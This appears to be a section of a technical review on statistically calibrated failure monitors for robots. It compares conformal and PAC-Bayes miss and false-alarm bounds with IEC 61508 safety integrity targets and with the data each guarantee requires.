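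The necessary lead time depends on the physical robot. The small drone in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) takes about half a second to stop. Its monitor receives 20 images per second, so it has to predict a collision 10 images ahead. People need more time, and they need to know in advance when to act. Test pilots, for example, need clear criteria for abandoning a maneuver before the aircraft becomes unsafe. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this need and calibrates the short-term risk on simulated flights.

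### When the average is not enough

Farid and colleagues object that conformal bounds hold only on average over calibration sets, while a developer usually has just one. In a toy problem with a 5% limit, the conformal warning rules met the limit on average, but many individual rules exceeded it. As with false alarms, about one in seven developers who use 19 episodes to calibrate for a 5% limit gets a true miss rate above 10%.

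Their alternative uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network drawn at random from a trained distribution. They count one error per episode, either a false alarm or a failure with no earlier alarm. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

true error ≤ training error + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N),

where N is the number of training episodes and K measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point.

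This stronger statement takes far more data. At 99% confidence, even if K were zero, the square root would add 34 percentage points with 30 episodes and 2.2 points with 10,000. The drone's monitor used 10,000 simulated environments to choose the starting distribution and another 10,000 to compute the bound. In the easier of two settings, the drone crashed in 25.3% of environments, or about 5,000 of the 20,000 simulations.

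| | Share of episodes that fail | Bound on total errors | Errors in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Arm grasping mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Arm grasping mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |

The bounds are close to the measured errors, but a bound on total errors doesn't show how many of them are misses. If all the errors allowed in the first row were misses, the monitor would miss half of the crashes. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms, and they can train the monitor to prioritize avoiding one over the other. They also note that when failures are rare, a monitor trained to minimize total errors may learn never to predict a failure.

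In 30 flights with the real drone, the monitor caught all 11 would-be crashes and raised three false alarms. With only 11 crashes to catch, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. After each alarm, Farid and colleagues repeated the flight without the monitor to see whether the drone would have crashed. This supplies the missing labels in a laboratory, but an operator can't do the same near people.

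Their objection applies to the average guarantee more than to conformal prediction. As Lindemann and colleagues note, conformal methods can also give guarantees for the particular calibration set. The earlier figure of 59 episodes also applies to misses, so 59 independent failures are enough to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, misses at most 5% of failures. That is about three times as many failures as the average guarantee requires. PAC-Bayes requires far more, but it bounds the error of a whole trained network, while the 59 failures only set the threshold of an existing detector.

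Repeatedly splitting the same data doesn't solve the problem. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* averages the thresholds from 32 random halves of its successful episodes. The result depends less on how the episodes happened to be split, but it still depends on which episodes the developer happened to collect.

### How functional safety standards count failures

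Engineers who certify emergency shutdowns and similar equipment already treat missed dangers and needless stops separately. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions, such as opening a valve when the pressure gets too high. A "demand" is an event that requires the function to act, so for a failure monitor, each failing episode is a demand.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 7. Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain that the measure depends on how often demands occur. The standard uses the average probability of failure on demand if demands come less than once a year, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour if they come more often or continuously. A rarely needed function can be broken for months without consequence, whereas the failure of one in constant use can lead directly to an accident.

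Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists the standard's targets for both measures at four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last two columns add the number of failed episodes a monitor needs to bound its miss probability at the upper limit of each range, first on average over calibration sets and then with 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failed episodes, average bound | Failed episodes, 95% confidence |
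|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 9 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 99 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 999 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The robotics papers discussed so far mostly set α between 5% and 25%. Nearly all of these values limit false alarms or prediction errors, so they don't belong in this table. A 5% limit on misses would fall in the SIL 1 range for failures per demand, but 20% or 25% would not. Meeting the 5% limit wouldn't be enough for a SIL 1 rating, because the standards also set requirements for the equipment, such as how many hardware faults it must tolerate.

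The per-hour column is usually the relevant one for a robot, since a learned policy fails much more often than once a year. Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts an hour and 5% of them fail, which is one failure an hour. A monitor that misses 5% of failures lets through one every 20 hours, or 0.05 per hour. The upper limit for SIL 1 is 0.00001 per hour, 5,000 times lower. Most failed towel folds hurt nobody, but even if only one failure in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate of missed dangerous failures would still be five times the limit. The miss bound would also have to hold for the dangerous failures alone, which could be harder to detect than the rest.

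A bound on the probability of missing each failure doesn't limit the number of missed failures if the robot starts failing more often. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) calculates the rate of hazardous events as the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. In its example, a valve with a mechanical backup protects a gas system. If demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the valve's maximum allowed probability of failure on demand falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

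The failure rate of Xu and colleagues' towel-folding robot rose from 4% to 42% when conditions changed. Even if the alarm had missed 5% of failures both before and after the change, the number of missed failures per 1,000 attempts would have risen from 2 to 21.

The example also shows that a monitor with a modest miss rate can still be useful. If a separate force limit stops 90% of the dangerous failures that the monitor misses, the combined miss rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. This requires the two protections to fail independently. If the monitor uses the same camera as the policy, a dirty lens may both cause the policy to fail and prevent the monitor from detecting the failure.

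A safety function can also act when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the expected number of spurious trips per unit of time as a separate measure that supplements the SIL targets. At 19 successful episodes an hour, a 5% false-alarm rate means about one needless stop an hour. The main reason to limit these stops is lost production, but a stop or restart can also create a hazard. When a railway signaling system trips, for example, people direct the trains by hand and may send two onto the same section of track. The false-alarm bound therefore also belongs in the safety claim for a robot that is holding a heavy load over someone.

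The standards also address protection that has stopped working without anyone noticing. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) notes that proof tests, in which engineers check the equipment at regular intervals, count favorably in the calculation for functions that act on demand. An operator could similarly test a failure monitor by staging known failures under the current conditions. Without such tests, the operator might not notice that the monitor's score no longer detects failures until a real failure occurs.

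### Where the failures would come from

Collecting the 999 failures needed for a 0.1% miss limit takes about 20,000 attempts if the robot fails 5% of the time and about 200,000 if it fails 0.5% of the time, so the claim is harder to support for a better policy. The threshold must also be below the lowest peak score among those failures, so a single failure that looked almost normal can push it into the range of scores from ordinary successes.

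Limiting unwarned failures as a share of all episodes is cheaper. As Feldman and colleagues show, this share is at most εβ, the miss limit times the policy's failure rate, so a reliable policy can make do with a looser miss limit. To keep unwarned failures below one in 1,000 episodes, a developer needs:

| Policy's failure rate | Miss limit | Failed episodes | Total episodes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
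| 20% | 0.5% | 199 | 995 |
| 5% | 2% | 49 | 980 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 900 |

The total stays close to 1,000 because the developer needs roughly 1/ε failures, and each takes 1/β episodes to find. The calculation assumes the developer knows the failure rate. Feldman and colleagues estimate it from the same demonstrations or replace it with a more cautious bound. If conditions change and the policy fails more often, the limit on unwarned failures no longer holds, even if the miss limit does.

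Simulation can produce thousands of failures, and most of the methods above rely on it. But simulated failures are exchangeable with real ones only if the simulator reproduces both how the robot fails and what its cameras see. A kind of failure that never occurs in the simulator doesn't affect the threshold.

### Matching the claim to the guarantee

| Claim | Guarantee needed | Data needed | What it leaves open |
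|---|---|---|---|
| "The monitor won't stop this job needlessly" | False-alarm bound for a whole successful episode | Successful episodes | Missed failures |
| "Operators will handle about this many stops a month" | Long-run rate counted in episodes | The outcome of each episode, including stopped ones | Which jobs and robots the stops affect |
| "The monitor will catch this failure in time" | Miss bound per failed episode, with a lead time | Failed episodes | False alarms and new kinds of failure |
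| "The predicted region holds at every step until the task ends" | Joint bound over the whole episode | Whole episodes with the true outcome at each step | Whether the robot can keep clear of the region |

The long-run guarantee works best for the second claim. With the success-only rule of Jadhav and colleagues and their 10% target, the number of false alarms stays within 21 of its target over any stretch of successes, whether or not the stretch starts on the first day, because the threshold can move only a limited distance between the start and the end of the stretch. If 950 of a month's 1,000 attempts would succeed, operators can expect between 74 and 116 false alarms, plus at most 50 correct alarms. The limits on false alarms hold even if the lighting, the towels or the policy changes.

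The guarantee is even more precise for a fleet. Suppose 100 robots share one threshold and 100,000 of their attempts in a month would succeed. If up to 99 other outcomes arrive while an episode is running, the permitted deviation grows from 21 to about 120, so the company can count on between 9,880 and 10,120 false alarms. But a fixed threshold from an unlucky calibration set would push every robot's false-alarm rate off target at once.

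The long-run framework of Lekeufack and colleagues works with any loss between 0 and 1, so a company could also control the average cost of the stops instead of their number. All this depends on someone judging whether each stopped attempt would have succeeded. The fleet's total can also stay on target while one robot under a bad lamp is interrupted in every attempt.

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, argues that users of a deployed system want to know how often it will act, how often it will defer to someone else, and how many errors it will make when it acts, all over a limited period. Episode-level coverage alone doesn't determine these quantities. Two monitors with the same false-alarm limit can produce very different workloads if one catches more failures.

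The episode-level guarantee is better for a person who depends on one job. It covers the event that matters to them, because one alarm interrupts the job and one missed failure can cause harm. It also applies from the first episode and needs no feedback. Luo and colleagues make a similar argument about drivers, most of whom will never be in more than one collision. A driver doesn't need to know whether one missed warning makes another more likely, but a company with many vehicles does.

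Luo and colleagues tried to reassure such companies by showing that the miss rate varied little over 100 random splits of a driving dataset. At a setting of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, or a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. With about 50 independent unsafe cases, chance would produce a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so there is no sign of clustering. But the test used only one trajectory from each scene, which removes the most likely source of clustering. When a fleet drives into the same fog, it meets many related cases at once.

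A long-run average over steps is too weak to support the fourth claim. Calibrating the largest error in each episode, as Zhou and colleagues do, supports the claim as long as conditions stay the same.

A developer could also apply the long-run method to misses, by updating the threshold only after failed episodes. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0475 and a timely alarm raises it by 0.0025. The number of misses then stays within 21 of 5% of the failures, whatever changes. This could be a good rule for dropped towels, but the monitor may miss 26 of the first 100 failures, and the threshold adjusts to a new kind of failure only after the monitor has missed it. If every alarm stops the robot, the only confirmed failures are the missed ones, so the threshold falls until the monitor stops nearly every attempt.
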